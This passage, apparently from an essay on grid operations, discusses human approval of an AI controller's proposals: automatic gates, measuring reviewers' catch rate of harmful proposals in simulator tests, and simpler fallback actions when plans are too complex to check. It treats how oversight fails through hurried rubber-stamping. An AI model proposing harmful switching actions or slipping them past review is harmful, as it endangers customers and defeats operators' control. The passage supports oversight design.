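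One reply is to ask operators for far fewer approvals. Automatic gates can check limits and power flows faster and more consistently than people, leaving operators the decisions that depend on information the software lacks. An operator may know that a contractor has opened a cabinet door, that a pump sounds wrong or that a hospital is running on its last generator. This also partly answers Bainbridge's point about the impossible task, because people can contribute information the AI lacks without being better at calculation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that human variability, which engineers often treat as a source of error, is an indispensable asset.

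Owners can also measure whether review works. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most of a good controller's proposals should be approved. Review time is more informative, because nobody can properly check 15 switching commands in a minute. The best measure is how many harmful proposals reviewers catch in realistic simulator tests where the right answer is known. If they catch almost none, the approval step adds almost no safety, and the owner should redesign it or narrow what the AI may do.

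The hardest cases are decisions too complicated for operators to check in time and too dangerous to leave to the AI. More training or a better display may help with some. For the rest, the owner could rule out the action or prepare a simpler one that operators can understand in time, such as disconnecting a pre-agreed group of customers. That may cost more or interrupt more people's supply than the AI's plan would have, if the AI's plan was right.
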